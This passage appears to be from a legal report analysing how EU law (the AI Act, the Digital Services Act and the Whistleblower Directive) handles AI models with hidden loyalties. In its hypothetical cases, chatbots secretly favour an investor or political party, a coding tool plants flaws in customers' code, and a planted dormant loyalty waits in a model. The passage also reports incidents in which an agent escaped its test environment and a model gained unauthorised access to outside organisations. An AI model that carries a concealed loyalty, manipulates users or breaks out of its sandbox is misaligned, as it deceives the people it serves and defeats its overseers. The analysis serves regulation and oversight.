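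The DSA defines an advertisement as information designed to promote somebody's message, which a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". In the investor case, the investor paid for shares in the company, not for favourable answers, so Article 26 would not apply even if the assistant were part of an online platform. Article 26 might apply if the investment agreement required the assistant to favour the investor's products, because part of the money would then arguably pay for promotion. The company would reply that the whole sum bought shares, and a regulator would need the contract or correspondence about it to show otherwise. Payment in kind, such as free computing power in return for favourable answers, could also count as remuneration, since the definition does not mention money.

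If the company favours its investor without receiving anything in return, it has no advertisement to label. The same applies to an owner who uses a platform's chatbot to promote another of his businesses for free. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may still prohibit hiding the commercial intent from consumers.

Political messages can be advertisements too, because the definition covers non-commercial purposes. If a party paid the platform in the election case to favour it, the platform would have to label the promotion and name the party. Article 26(3) would also forbid the platform from targeting the paid message by profiling users with sensitive data, including their political opinions, even if the message were labelled. But if the owner favoured the party out of conviction rather than for payment, Article 26 would require nothing, although voters would receive the same slanted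 answers.

### Whether a chatbot's words are part of an online interface

Article 25 of the DSA forbids platforms to design or run their online interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps. A chatbot is software, but the definition leaves unclear whether its individual sentences are part of the interface.

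One argument against including them is that the legislators described features of interface design. Recital 67 refers to the "structure, design or functionalities" of an interface, and Article 25's examples concern buttons that stand out, repeated pop-ups and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. If every sentence on the screen belonged to the interface, a platform might also be responsible under Article 25 for every misleading post by a user. That would conflict with Article 6, which generally protects platforms from liability for users' illegal content until they know about it.

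This objection is weaker for a chatbot, because the provider's own system writes the answers and people use the service by conversing with it. Recital 67 also condemns design choices that direct users to actions that benefit the provider but may not be in the users' interests. A chatbot that steers voters to benefit its owner fits that description if the owner's benefit counts as the provider's.

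The Commission's fine against X supports a broad reading of the rules on deceptive design. According to Cook and Chan, regulators found that the platform's blue checkmarks involved "deceptive design practices" and could expose users to scams and manipulation. A checkmark misleads people through what they take it to mean, not by obstructing them or hiding a button. A chatbot with a hidden loyalty similarly misleads people who take it to be impartial. X is challenging the fine in court, so the precedent may not hold.

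A regulator would do best to build its case on the platform's design decision and use the chatbot's answers as evidence of that decision's effect. In the election case, it would allege that the platform designed its chatbot to favour a party and presented it to voters as a neutral assistant. That allegation fits the wording of Article 25 better than a complaint about one misleading sentence.

### The exclusion for consumer and data protection law

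Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a platform's assistant misleads a consumer about the investor's products, consumer law therefore normally applies instead. Article 25 is more useful to a business that uses the same assistant to choose a supplier, because the directive does not protect businesses, while Article 25 protects every "recipient of the service", which includes companies.

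The election case is outside the directive too, but the GDPR is a bigger obstacle to applying the DSA's ban. Future of Privacy Forum interprets the ban, in Article 25, as applying only where the GDPR does not. On a broad reading of that limit, Article 25 would rarely apply to chatbots, since they process personal data in almost every conversation with a logged-in user.

The exclusion refers to "practices", so it should depend on whether the manipulation itself uses personal data. If the chatbot gives every voter the same slant, the manipulation does not use personal data, and Article 25 applies. If the chatbot uses what each voter has revealed to choose the most persuasive argument, the GDPR probably governs this more sophisticated manipulation instead. That would not make it lawful, because the GDPR's fairness principle forbids processing personal data in ways that are unexpected or misleading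 to the person concerned.

Article 25 contains no similar exclusion for the AI Act, so an untailored campaign to steer voters could breach both laws. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the relationship between the two bans needs further guidance. Article 25 is attractive to a regulator in an election case because it does not require significant harm.

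## Who enforces the two laws, and with what penalties

A chatbot that secretly steers voters could breach both the AI Act and the DSA, and the European Commission would then enforce both laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission acts through its AI Office. For other products, the regulator depends on who built the model and where the company offers it.

### Which authority is responsible

The July 2026 amendments rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It is also the sole supervisor of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine.

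The rule on own models has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices; critical infrastructure; certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions; and systems for the administration of justice. Annex III puts systems for courts and systems for influencing elections in the same point, but the exception covers only justice, so the AI Office supervises the election systems.

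National authorities supervise the remaining AI systems, except those of the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. They also supervise most deployers, because the AI Office has authority over a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider.

| Case | Who supervises the AI system | Who supervises the model | Who enforces the DSA |
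|---|---|---|---|
| Election | AI Office | AI Office | Commission |
| Investor, assistant built on the company's own model | AI Office | AI Office | Usually nobody |
| Investor, assistant built on a licensed model | National authority | AI Office | Usually nobody |
| Software, tool sold by the model's developer | AI Office; national authority for the customer | AI Office | Usually nobody |

The row that matches the product also applies to the dormant case. A national authority investigating an assistant built on a licensed model may need to know what is in that model. It has no powers over the model's developer, but it can ask the Commission to use its own powers. If it suspects a system that the AI Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

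Under the DSA, only the Commission can enforce the duties of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks. For these platforms, it shares enforcement of the rules on recommendations, advertising and deceptive design with the national coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator can no longer act on a case once the Commission opens proceedings. Only national coordinators enforce the DSA against smaller platforms.

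### Investigating an AI system

Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. It can ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers with false or misleading information. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and retain documents.

AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms, and question staff and record their answers. Questioning is useful where an owner ordered the hidden loyalty orally and nobody wrote it down. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not demand the AI Office's case file. Officials can inspect only premises in the EU, so if a developer keeps its training records in California, the AI Office would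 have to order it to send the records, under threat of daily penalties.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, for example to retrain the model and let outside experts test it. If the AI Office makes these commitments binding, it closes the case, but it can reopen the case if the company gave incomplete information. Without binding commitments, the Office sends the company preliminary findings, hears its response and may then issue a decision that orders changes and imposes a fine. The Office must publish its decisions and name the parties.

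### Investigating a model

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documentation and other information from model providers. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can then ask the provider to take measures, up to withdrawing or recalling the model.

An evaluation is likely to reveal more about a hidden loyalty than a request for documents, because the documents may be false. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to request the model's weights, access to its internal state during a conversation, and every level of access the provider's employees have. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing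 Act*, these rules have been in force since 10 August 2026. They also allow urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and finds a prima facie infringement.

Articles 91 to 93 do not give the AI Office power to search premises. But if the same company makes the model and the chatbot, the Office can inspect the company over the chatbot. Article 75a limits the use of what it finds to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, so the Office could arguably use those records in a case about the model. The company might reply that officials must state the subject of an inspection beforehand and may not use one investigation as a pretext for another.

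The Commission has five years to fine a model provider. If the conduct continues, the period starts only when the conduct ends, which helps when hidden loyalties are discovered late. Each formal request restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft with similar rules for AI systems. The Commission consulted on the draft until 9 November.

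### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

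In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had asked developers how they stop humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

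On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two incidents from the summer. According to the summary in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

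Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). If the Court of Justice decides that dispute based on the Act's exclusion for testing before release, its ruling would also affect hidden loyalties found in unreleased models.

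None of these reports mentions a question about whose interests a model serves. The questions about theft come closest, but they do not cover tampering by insiders. The AI Office could ask about this directly, since Article 91 entitles it to the documentation that must explain key design choices.

The AI Office has few people to follow up the answers it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. These may work well for an honest company whose duty is unclear, but they are of little use against one that is hiding something.

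### When DSA compliance counts under the AI Act

Recital 118 of the AI Act concerns AI models embedded in very large platforms. The DSA's risk rules apply to these models, so the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met under the recital, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. This presumption can cover only duties with a counterpart in the DSA, chiefly the risk assessment under Article 55, so it does not help a company accused of manipulation or false documentation.

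Read literally, the presumption would often still apply to a model with a concealed loyalty. The DSA covers risks to elections, so a loyalty that steers voters does not create a risk outside the DSA. A risk that the company has kept secret has also not been "identified". The exception fits better if a loyalty lets one person secretly control the model, because loss of control has no clear counterpart among the DSA's risks.

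That reading would allow a company to escape its AI Act duty by breaching the DSA. The presumption makes sense only because the platform is already managing the risk under the DSA, and a platform that leaves the loyalty out of its DSA assessment is not managing it. A recital also cannot create an exemption that no article contains. Recital 32 of the 2026 amendments supports the stricter view for AI systems. It makes the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" but preserves the AI Office's power to act against breaches afterwards. A company that looked diligently but missed a loyalty planted by an employee would have a much better claim to the presumption.

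Recital 32 also requires the company's agreement before authorities can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. If DSA investigators found the owner's order to favour a party, the AI Office would have to obtain it separately without that agreement. But the finding might still give the AI Office grounds to open its own investigation. In *Spanish Banks* (1992), a competition case, the Court of Justice let national authorities open their own investigations because of information they could not use as evidence.

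### The fine ceilings

Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act set its maximum fines. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. The DSA uses percentages only. The last column shows the maximum fines for a hypothetical company with a worldwide annual turnover of €50 billion.

| Breach | Ceiling | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation ban, AI Act | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €3.5 billion |
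| DSA duties, including risk assessment and deceptive design | 6% | €3 billion |
| Duties of model providers, including answering requests truthfully | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |
| False information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €500 million |
| False information in a DSA investigation | 1% | €500 million |
| Daily penalty for defying certain decisions, AI systems and DSA | 5% of average daily turnover | About €6.8 million a day |

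Christoph gives a 1% ceiling for model providers that withhold information, but Osborne Clarke's text of Article 101 sets 3% for this too. At 3%, a model provider gains less from lying than a platform does, because the ceiling for a false answer is the same as for the breach it conceals. A platform risks €500 million for lying about its chatbot but €3.5 billion if it admits to manipulation, so lying may look attractive.

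Fines can be far below the maximum, as with X's €120 million DSA fine. Authorities weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, among other factors. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, they also weigh the company's cooperation and any financial gain.

For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 applies the lower of the two figures. If the assistant's developer in the investor case had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for manipulation would be €1.4 million. Article 101 has no such rule, so the same company could in theory be fined up to €15 million for false model documentation, although the fine must be proportionate.

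### When a person's act counts as the company's

Article 101 of the AI Act and the DSA both let the Commission fine only intentional or negligent conduct. Article 99 of the AI Act lists intention and negligence only among the factors that authorities consider. A company could still argue that Article 99 fines require fault, because the Court of Justice required it for GDPR fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), and the GDPR also lists intention and negligence only as factors. Under either law, an order to remove the loyalty does not require fault.

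An executive's order is easy to attribute to the company. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), a cartel case, the Court held that a company is liable for an infringement by a person authorised to act for it, even if its principal managers knew nothing about it. *Deutsche Wohnen* applies similar reasoning to anyone who acts in the course of the company's business and on its behalf. An owner with no formal post may not fit that description, but the staff who carry out the owner's order do.

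A lone employee who plants a loyalty for a foreign state acts in the course of the business but hardly on the company's behalf. Employees who fix prices usually do so for their employer's benefit, so the cartel cases are a poor comparison. The outcome could depend on the employee's official tasks. If the same person also wrote the training section of the model's documentation, they did so for the company, which then arguably gave a false account on purpose.

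The Commission could instead rely on the company's own negligence in controlling changes to the model's training. A company that was not negligent might still have to correct the model, but the Commission should not fine it.

### Two fines for the same conduct

In the election case, the maximum fines for manipulation, DSA breaches and breaches of model duties add up to €8 billion, or 16% of the invented company's turnover. Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the Court of Justice applies it to administrative fines that are severe enough to be criminal in nature.

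The leading case on double punishment is *bpost* (2022), where two Belgian authorities fined the postal company over the same rebate system. The Court held that two proceedings cover the same offence if the facts are the same, even if the authorities apply different laws. It still allowed a second set of proceedings if clear rules make it predictable and the authorities coordinate, act close together in time and keep the combined penalty proportionate. Under Recital 32 of the 2026 amendments, authorities should coordinate in much the same way and must take earlier final fines into account.

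The Commission could therefore probably pursue the platform under both laws, but not simply add the maximum fines together. The fines would be easier to defend if each punished different conduct. Steering voters and giving the AI Office false documentation about the model are separate acts, whereas the manipulation ban and the DSA's ban on deceptive design could both apply to the same answers.

The protection against double punishment covers only the person already punished. In *Orsi and Baldetti* (2017), the Court of Justice allowed Italy to prosecute two managers after tax authorities had fined their companies. Likewise, a fine on the platform would not prevent a national prosecutor from charging its owner.

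### Assessing one's own concealed conduct

Both laws require a company to assess risks, including any it created by secretly ordering a hidden loyalty. Such a company could object that an honest assessment would be a confession. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to hand over documents and state facts, even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not compel answers that would amount to admitting it.

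The duty to keep accurate training records easily passes this test, but risk assessments are harder to judge. Stating that the owner ordered the chatbot to favour a party reports a fact, but rating the resulting risk of manipulation comes close to conceding a breach of Article 5. The company can also point out that the law requires the assessment before any investigation has begun, so it cannot dispute a particular question with an opposing lawyer.

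The objection probably doesn't justify skipping the risk assessment altogether. The duty applies to every large platform and leading model developer, whether or not it is under suspicion, and a company can comply by withdrawing the order and recording that it did so. A court worried about fairness could keep the duty but restrict how the Commission uses the assessment. Recital 32's consent rule already restricts that use to some extent.

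Individuals have stronger protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court held that a person may refuse to answer a regulator if the answers could expose them to punishment of a criminal nature. An executive questioned during an inspection could rely on this if a national prosecutor might later use the answers, even though the AI Act's fine would fall on the company.

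## Which of these breaches the Whistleblower Directive covers

An owner who orders a hidden loyalty orally leaves little evidence for inspectors, so the authorities may depend on an employee who heard the order. The Whistleblower Directive protects that employee from retaliation only for reporting certain breaches of EU law. It clearly covers breaches of the AI Act but probably not breaches of the DSA as such, even where one order breaks both laws.

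### How the Directive's scope works

Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers three groups of breaches:

- breaches of the EU laws that its annex lists, in ten areas that include product safety, consumer protection, and privacy and network security
- breaches that affect the EU's own finances, such as fraud with EU grants
- breaches relating to the internal market, including breaches of competition and state aid rules and certain corporate tax arrangements

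Hinck and van den Boom (2025) note in *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement* that the Directive's stated purpose is to improve the enforcement of EU law, and not primarily to protect workers or freedom of expression. A report must therefore concern a rule that the Directive covers, however serious the harm it describes.

The Directive does not cover everything that would trouble an insider. A chatbot with a hidden loyalty may violate its developer's published model specification, but neither that document nor the voluntary Code of Practice is EU law. If a signatory gives its evaluators less time than the Code calls for, an employee who reports this is reporting a breach of EU law only if the evaluation also falls short of what Article 55 of the AI Act requires.

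Reporters qualify for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and within the Directive's scope, even if they were wrong about the law.

The Directive also does not change the rules on classified information and legal professional privilege. In the software case, an engineer who finds planted flaws in the code can report them, but an employee who learned of the foreign state's role from a classified briefing could not rely on the Directive to disclose it.

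### Conduct that respects the letter of the law

Article 5 of the Directive defines breaches as acts or omissions that are unlawful or that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules", so it can protect someone who reports conduct that no authority could punish.

A hidden loyalty gives companies several ways to defeat the purpose of a rule. A platform that deliberately leaves elections out of its documents probably keeps its system out of the AI Act's high-risk category for systems that influence elections, but it defeats the purpose of that category. Since the duties for that category apply only from December 2027, an insider who reported this in 2026 would have to present it as a potential breach.

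The Commission's threshold for modified models offers another example, because a company that adds a little training to another company's model usually has no duty to document it. Suppose a developer has a nominally independent firm do the small amount of training that plants the loyalty. If nobody can show that the firm acted on the developer's behalf, neither company has to record the loyalty. Both have arguably complied with Article 53, but only through an arrangement designed to defeat its purpose.

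The reporter still needs a particular rule whose purpose the conduct defeats. Harming one of the AI Act's general aims is not enough, because those aims include protecting democracy, and almost any objectionable use of AI would then count as a breach. A company also does not defeat the Act's purpose by using an exclusion as the legislators intended. The research exclusion, for example, permits researchers to study a model with hidden loyalties that they will never release. It would be different if a company called its model a research project while its sales staff relied on it every day.

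Some national laws define breaches more narrowly than the Directive does. The European Pirate Party's *Consultation Response* (2026) notes that in 2024 the Commission found that several Member States had left conduct that defeats a rule's purpose out of their definitions. In those countries, an employee who reports a loophole has less protection than the Directive requires.

### Unreleased models and attempts at concealment

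The Directive protects reports of "information on breaches", which includes reasonable suspicions. The breaches must have occurred or be "very likely to occur". Information about attempts to conceal them also counts.

The Directive's coverage of potential breaches matters most before a model's release, because the AI Act excludes most development work at that stage. Suppose a member of a chatbot's training team discovers, six weeks before launch, that the chatbot favours a political party on the owner's orders. The company has not yet breached the manipulation ban, because the chatbot is not on the market. But launching it unchanged would breach the ban, and the employee can report this before the launch.

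An early experiment that may never become a product would not meet the "very likely" standard. The difficult cases lie between these two. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI insiders, consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use would qualify. The answer depends mostly on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market under the AI Act. The Commission thinks it sometimes does, and in those cases an insider can report an actual breach.

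If a chief executive in California uses a loyal system only to design its successor, there may be nothing to report under the AI Act until the successor is very likely to be released in the EU. An insider who discovers this scenario, the one that most worries Forethought, may therefore have the weakest claim to protection when a warning would be most useful.

The Directive's reference to concealment covers only the concealment of breaches, so secrecy about a lawful preference, such as one for a football club, does not count. The reference does help people who see only the cover-up. For example, a system administrator whose manager orders the deletion of old chatbot prompts a week before an audit may never have seen the hidden loyalty, but could reasonably suspect that the prompts contained evidence of it.

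The breach can also be at another organisation that the reporter had contact with through work. In the election case, a campaign worker might attend a meeting where the platform's owner offers the chatbot's help. The party has no duties under the AI Act, but the worker has information about a breach at the platform. In the software case, the customer's engineers have information about a breach at the tool's developer.

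### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, headed *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* (2024), provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". The article has applied since 2 August 2026. DATUREX's *Recital 172* (2024), a copy of the relevant recital, explains that EU law should protect people who report infringements of the Act.

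Article 87 of the AI Act covers reports of any breach of the Act, however minor. Such breaches include a prohibited manipulative system, documentation that omits the real reason for a training choice, and a systemic-risk assessment that leaves out a known loyalty. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity.

This breadth helps insiders because they do not have to rely on the manipulation ban and its harm requirement. An employee who knows that the company trained its model to serve an investor and left this out of the records can report the omission, which is easier to establish than prohibited manipulation.

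The Directive may still not cover a report made before the company's duties apply. Suppose an employee reports in January 2027 that the documentation of an older model hides a loyalty. If the provider has until August 2027 to comply, it has not yet breached Article 53. The employee would have to argue that a breach is very likely because the company plans to leave the documentation unchanged after the deadline.

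One possible objection is that the Directive's annex does not mention the AI Act. The consolidated text of 30 December 2024 did not include it there, and the title of the European Parliament and Council's July 2026 regulation lists three regulations that it amends, but not the Directive. Members of NEIWA, the network of national whistleblowing authorities, have complained that it is unclear how later EU laws relate to Article 2 of the Directive (NEIWA, 2026).

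A comparison with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates how the largest digital companies treat competitors and business customers, suggests that the missing entry does not matter. The DMA's Article 43 applies the Directive to DMA breaches, and Article 51 adds the DMA to the annex. Prighter's *Recital 103* (2025) reproduces the DMA's explanation that the addition was meant "to enhance legal certainty" and that the Directive applies even before Member States adopt national measures. The AI Act has no such recital, but its Article 87 applies the Directive as directly as the DMA's Article 43 does. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that the Commission also regards breaches of the AI Act as within the Directive's scope from 2 August 2026.

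Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive as a whole, including its definition of "breaches", which covers conduct that defeats a law's purpose without violating it. An employer could argue that such conduct is not an "infringement", the narrower-sounding word Article 87 uses, but nothing in Recital 172 suggests that AI insiders should have less protection than others. Koivula and Koch also read the Directive as covering attempts to circumvent the letter of the law. An insider who can identify an outright violation is still safer than one who reports the use of a loophole.

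### Why the DSA is different

The Whistleblower Directive's annex does not list the DSA. The consolidated Directive lists six laws that have amended it, on crowdfunding, digital markets, crypto-assets, fluorinated gases, money laundering and corporate sustainability. The DSA is not one of them, and it has no equivalent of Article 87 of the AI Act. In April 2026 the European Pirate Party was still asking the Commission to add the DSA to the annex "without delay".

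The EU adopted the DMA and the DSA within weeks of each other in 2022. The legislators expressly applied the Directive to the DMA, so it is hard to argue that they meant it to cover the DSA too without saying so.

The confusion comes partly from the Commission's online reporting tools, one for each law, which it launched on 30 April 2024. On its page for the DSA tool, *Securing the Digital Space*, the Commission invites inside information about recommender systems, risk assessments and "civic discourse and electoral processes", which describes the election case well. According to DataGuidance (2024), a legal news service, the Commission presented both tools as ways to provide information "without fear of reprisals".

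A reporting tool does not create legal protection from dismissal. The DSA page promises anonymity and data protection but does not mention the Directive. That omission alone proves little, because the equivalent page for the DMA, the European Commission's *Whistleblower tool*, does not mention it either. Protection depends on Article 6(4) of the Directive, which protects people who report to EU institutions under the same conditions as those who report to national authorities, but only for breaches within the Directive's scope.

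Anonymity protects a reporter only until someone works out who they are, which may be easy if only three people heard an oral order. Hinck and van den Boom ask what rights an informant using the DMA tool would have if their identity became known. The Directive applies there in principle, but a person who reports only a DSA breach may have no rights under the Directive.

The gap affects the Commission's investigation of Grok. An employee who told the Commission that nobody at X had assessed the chatbot's risks before launch would be reporting a DSA breach. If the employee knew nothing about Grok's documentation or behaviour, the same report would not obviously describe a breach of the AI Act.

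The DMA covers one kind of hidden loyalty. It restricts gatekeepers, the large platform companies the Commission has designated under it, from favouring their own services over those of their business users. If a gatekeeper's search engine secretly did this through its AI answers, an employee could report a possible DMA breach and rely on the Directive's annex. The DMA would not cover answers that secretly favoured a political party.

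### Consumer protection

An insider who cannot rely on the DSA is protected only if the same conduct breaches another law that the Whistleblower Directive covers. The directive's annex lists the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so it clearly covers an employee who reports that an assistant misleads consumers about an investor's products. It covered such reports before August 2026 too, whether or not the assistant fell under the AI Act.

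Consumer law may not cover the same answer if the user is a business. An employee who reports that the assistant steers companies towards the investor's products would then have to rely on the AI Act, whose ban on manipulation may not cover a slight slant. If the developer made its own general-purpose model, the Act's documentation duties are probably a better basis for the report.

In the election case, the company's marketing of the chatbot can be a commercial practice, though persuading someone to vote for a party is not. A company that sells subscriptions to a "neutral" assistant it has ordered to favour a party misleads customers about what they are buying. The argument is less certain for a free chatbot, because the company could deny that using it involves any commercial decision. The annex also includes the directive on digital content and services, which covers some services that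 people get in return for their personal data. A slanted assistant may not be what such users could reasonably expect. But that directive mainly gives consumers remedies against the supplier, and an employer could dispute whether supplying such an assistant is "unlawful" in the sense of the Whistleblower Directive.

### Data protection and network security

The annex includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the chatbot infers each voter's political opinions and uses them to choose its arguments, an employee can report unfair processing of sensitive data. If it slants its answers the same way for everyone, the GDPR is much less useful. The company may have misdescribed why it processes users' conversations, but that is a weak basis for reporting a plan to influence an election.

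These two substitutes are a poor match for the DSA's ban on deceptive design, because the ban excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. An insider can therefore often use the Whistleblower Directive where the ban does not apply, but gets the least help from it where the ban is most useful, against a political slant that is the same for every voter.

Data protection law helps more in the software case. The GDPR requires companies to secure the personal data they hold, so if a customer learned of the planted flaws and kept running the weakened software, its employees could report that failure. The annex also includes the EU's 2016 directive on network and information security. A newer directive, NIS2, has replaced it, and references to the old law count as references to the new one. The European Pirate Party nevertheless wants the annex to mention NIS2 explicitly.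 NIS2 applies mainly to organisations in important sectors, so whether it covers the coding tool's developer depends on what else the developer does.

### The clause on the internal market

The most ambitious argument for covering the DSA without adding it to the Directive's annex relies on Article 2(1)(c), which covers breaches "relating to the internal market". The DSA's full title refers to a single market for digital services. Article 2(1)(c) introduces competition and state aid with the word "including", which suggests that it covers other breaches too. On this reading, the Directive already protects a report of an incomplete DSA risk assessment.

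The argument is too broad because it would make most of the annex unnecessary. The EU based many of the listed laws, including the DMA and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, on its power to regulate the internal market, so Article 2(1)(c) would already cover breaches of them. EUbusiness's summary of the clause mentions only competition and corporate tax. It adds that the Commission will consider extending the Directive when it proposes new laws, which would make little sense if the Directive covered internal market laws automatically.

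A court could still take a middle view and hold that the clause covers breaches that directly obstruct trade between Member States. Secretly demoting foreign suppliers on a platform might then qualify, but failing to assess a risk to a national election probably would not. The clause covers breaches of competition law much more clearly. If a dominant company's assistant secretly favoured the company's own products, an employee could report a possible abuse of dominance. The investor's assistant is unlikely to have enough market power for this to apply.

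The clause may therefore be more useful to an insider as evidence of a reasonable belief than as a correct statement of the law. The Commission invites DSA reports through its tool, the clause is openly worded, and few engineers could be expected to know how the annex works. An employer would answer that anyone who took legal advice first should have known the belief was wrong.

### National laws that go further

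Article 2(2) of the Directive lets Member States protect reports about other areas of law, and several have done so. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers failures to comply with almost any legal obligation, apart from those in the worker's own contract. French law covers violations of EU law generally, as well as threats or harm to the public interest. Both should cover breaches of the DSA. The Irish rule is particularly important because X and Meta run their EU services from Dublin.

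An engineer in Dublin who reports an incomplete risk assessment may thus have secure protection, while a colleague who reports the same omission in a country that copied only the Directive's list does not. NEIWA says such differences complicate cases that cross borders. It also mentions an unnamed Member State that recently extended its law to all criminal offences against the economy and official duty, including bribery. That extension would help a whistleblower in the election case if the party had bribed a public official, but not if the owner had acted out of conviction.

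### The Commission's evaluation and proposals for reform

Article 27(3) required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive works and whether to extend its scope, but the Commission missed that date. It had opened a consultation in August 2025 and planned to finish the evaluation by the end of 2026, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*. On 27 November 2026, national experts were still discussing preliminary findings from the supporting study, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* by the Slovenian anti-corruption authority (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

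The proposals differ in how much they would change. The European Pirate Party wants to add the DSA to the annex and to cover harms from AI systems outside the AI Act's rules. NEIWA wants a minimum standard for all serious wrongdoing, including breaches of national law but not personal grievances. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of the people it consulted find the scope too narrow. It warns that limiting protection to specific areas may discourage reporting, but does not recommend a particular list.

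Hidden loyalties support NEIWA's case for a general standard. An employee who overhears an order to slant a chatbot knows what the company intends to do, but not whether the model is licensed, whether its users count as consumers or whether it processes sensitive data. Under the current Directive, each of these facts can affect whether a report is protected.

Adding only the DSA to the Directive would be quicker. All six amendments to the Directive so far were made by other EU laws, most of which only added their own titles to its annex, so legislators could add the DSA through the next digital law without rewriting the Directive. This change would not help an insider whose company sells a coding tool or another product outside the DSA.

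### The four cases

The table assumes that the employee reports in December 2026, that the breach is in the EU, and that national law offers no more than the Directive.

| Case | What the insider reports | Basis for protection | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | The order to steer voters breaches the manipulation ban | Article 87 of the AI Act | Secure, though the company may deny significant harm |
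| Election | The platform left the order out of its own model's documentation or systemic-risk assessment | Article 87 | Secure if that model owes these duties; unavailable if the platform licensed the model |
| Election | The platform left the order out of its DSA risk assessment | Internal market clause | Weak |
| Investor | The assistant misleads consumers | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Secure |
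| Investor | The assistant misleads businesses | Article 87 | Uncertain if the slant is slight |
| Software | The developer failed to protect one of the most advanced models against tampering | Article 87 | Secure |
| Software | The tool plants flaws in customers' code | Article 87, or data protection and network security law | Depends on the tool, the customer and the data at risk |
| Dormant | The company sells the model with incomplete documentation | Article 87 | Fairly secure, even if the company did not know |
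| Dormant | A colleague planted a loyalty in a model that has no release date | Article 87, as a potential breach | Weak until release becomes very likely |

Protection differs most in the election case. An engineer who sends the owner's written order to the AI Office as evidence of manipulation has a secure basis for protection. If the engineer sends the same order to the Commission's DSA team and mentions only the missing risk assessment, the basis is weak, even though the employer has the same motive to retaliate.

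Describing both breaches in one report reduces the danger but may not remove it. Article 21(7) of the Directive protects reporters from liability, for instance for disclosing trade secrets, if they reasonably believed that the report was necessary to reveal a covered breach. Disclosing the order clearly meets that condition. Disclosing a confidential draft of the DSA risk assessment is harder to justify, unless the draft shows that the company knew its chatbot was misleading voters.

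Coverage also differs between the chatbot and the feed. If the platform also secretly raised the ranking of posts by the owner's political ally, its terms would breach Article 27 of the DSA. To be covered by the Directive, an employee who reported only this would have to argue that the false terms misled consumers, or that the ranking was a manipulative technique likely to cause significant harm. Both arguments are possible, but neither is as simple as showing the breach of Article 27.

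## Which insiders the Directive protects, and from when

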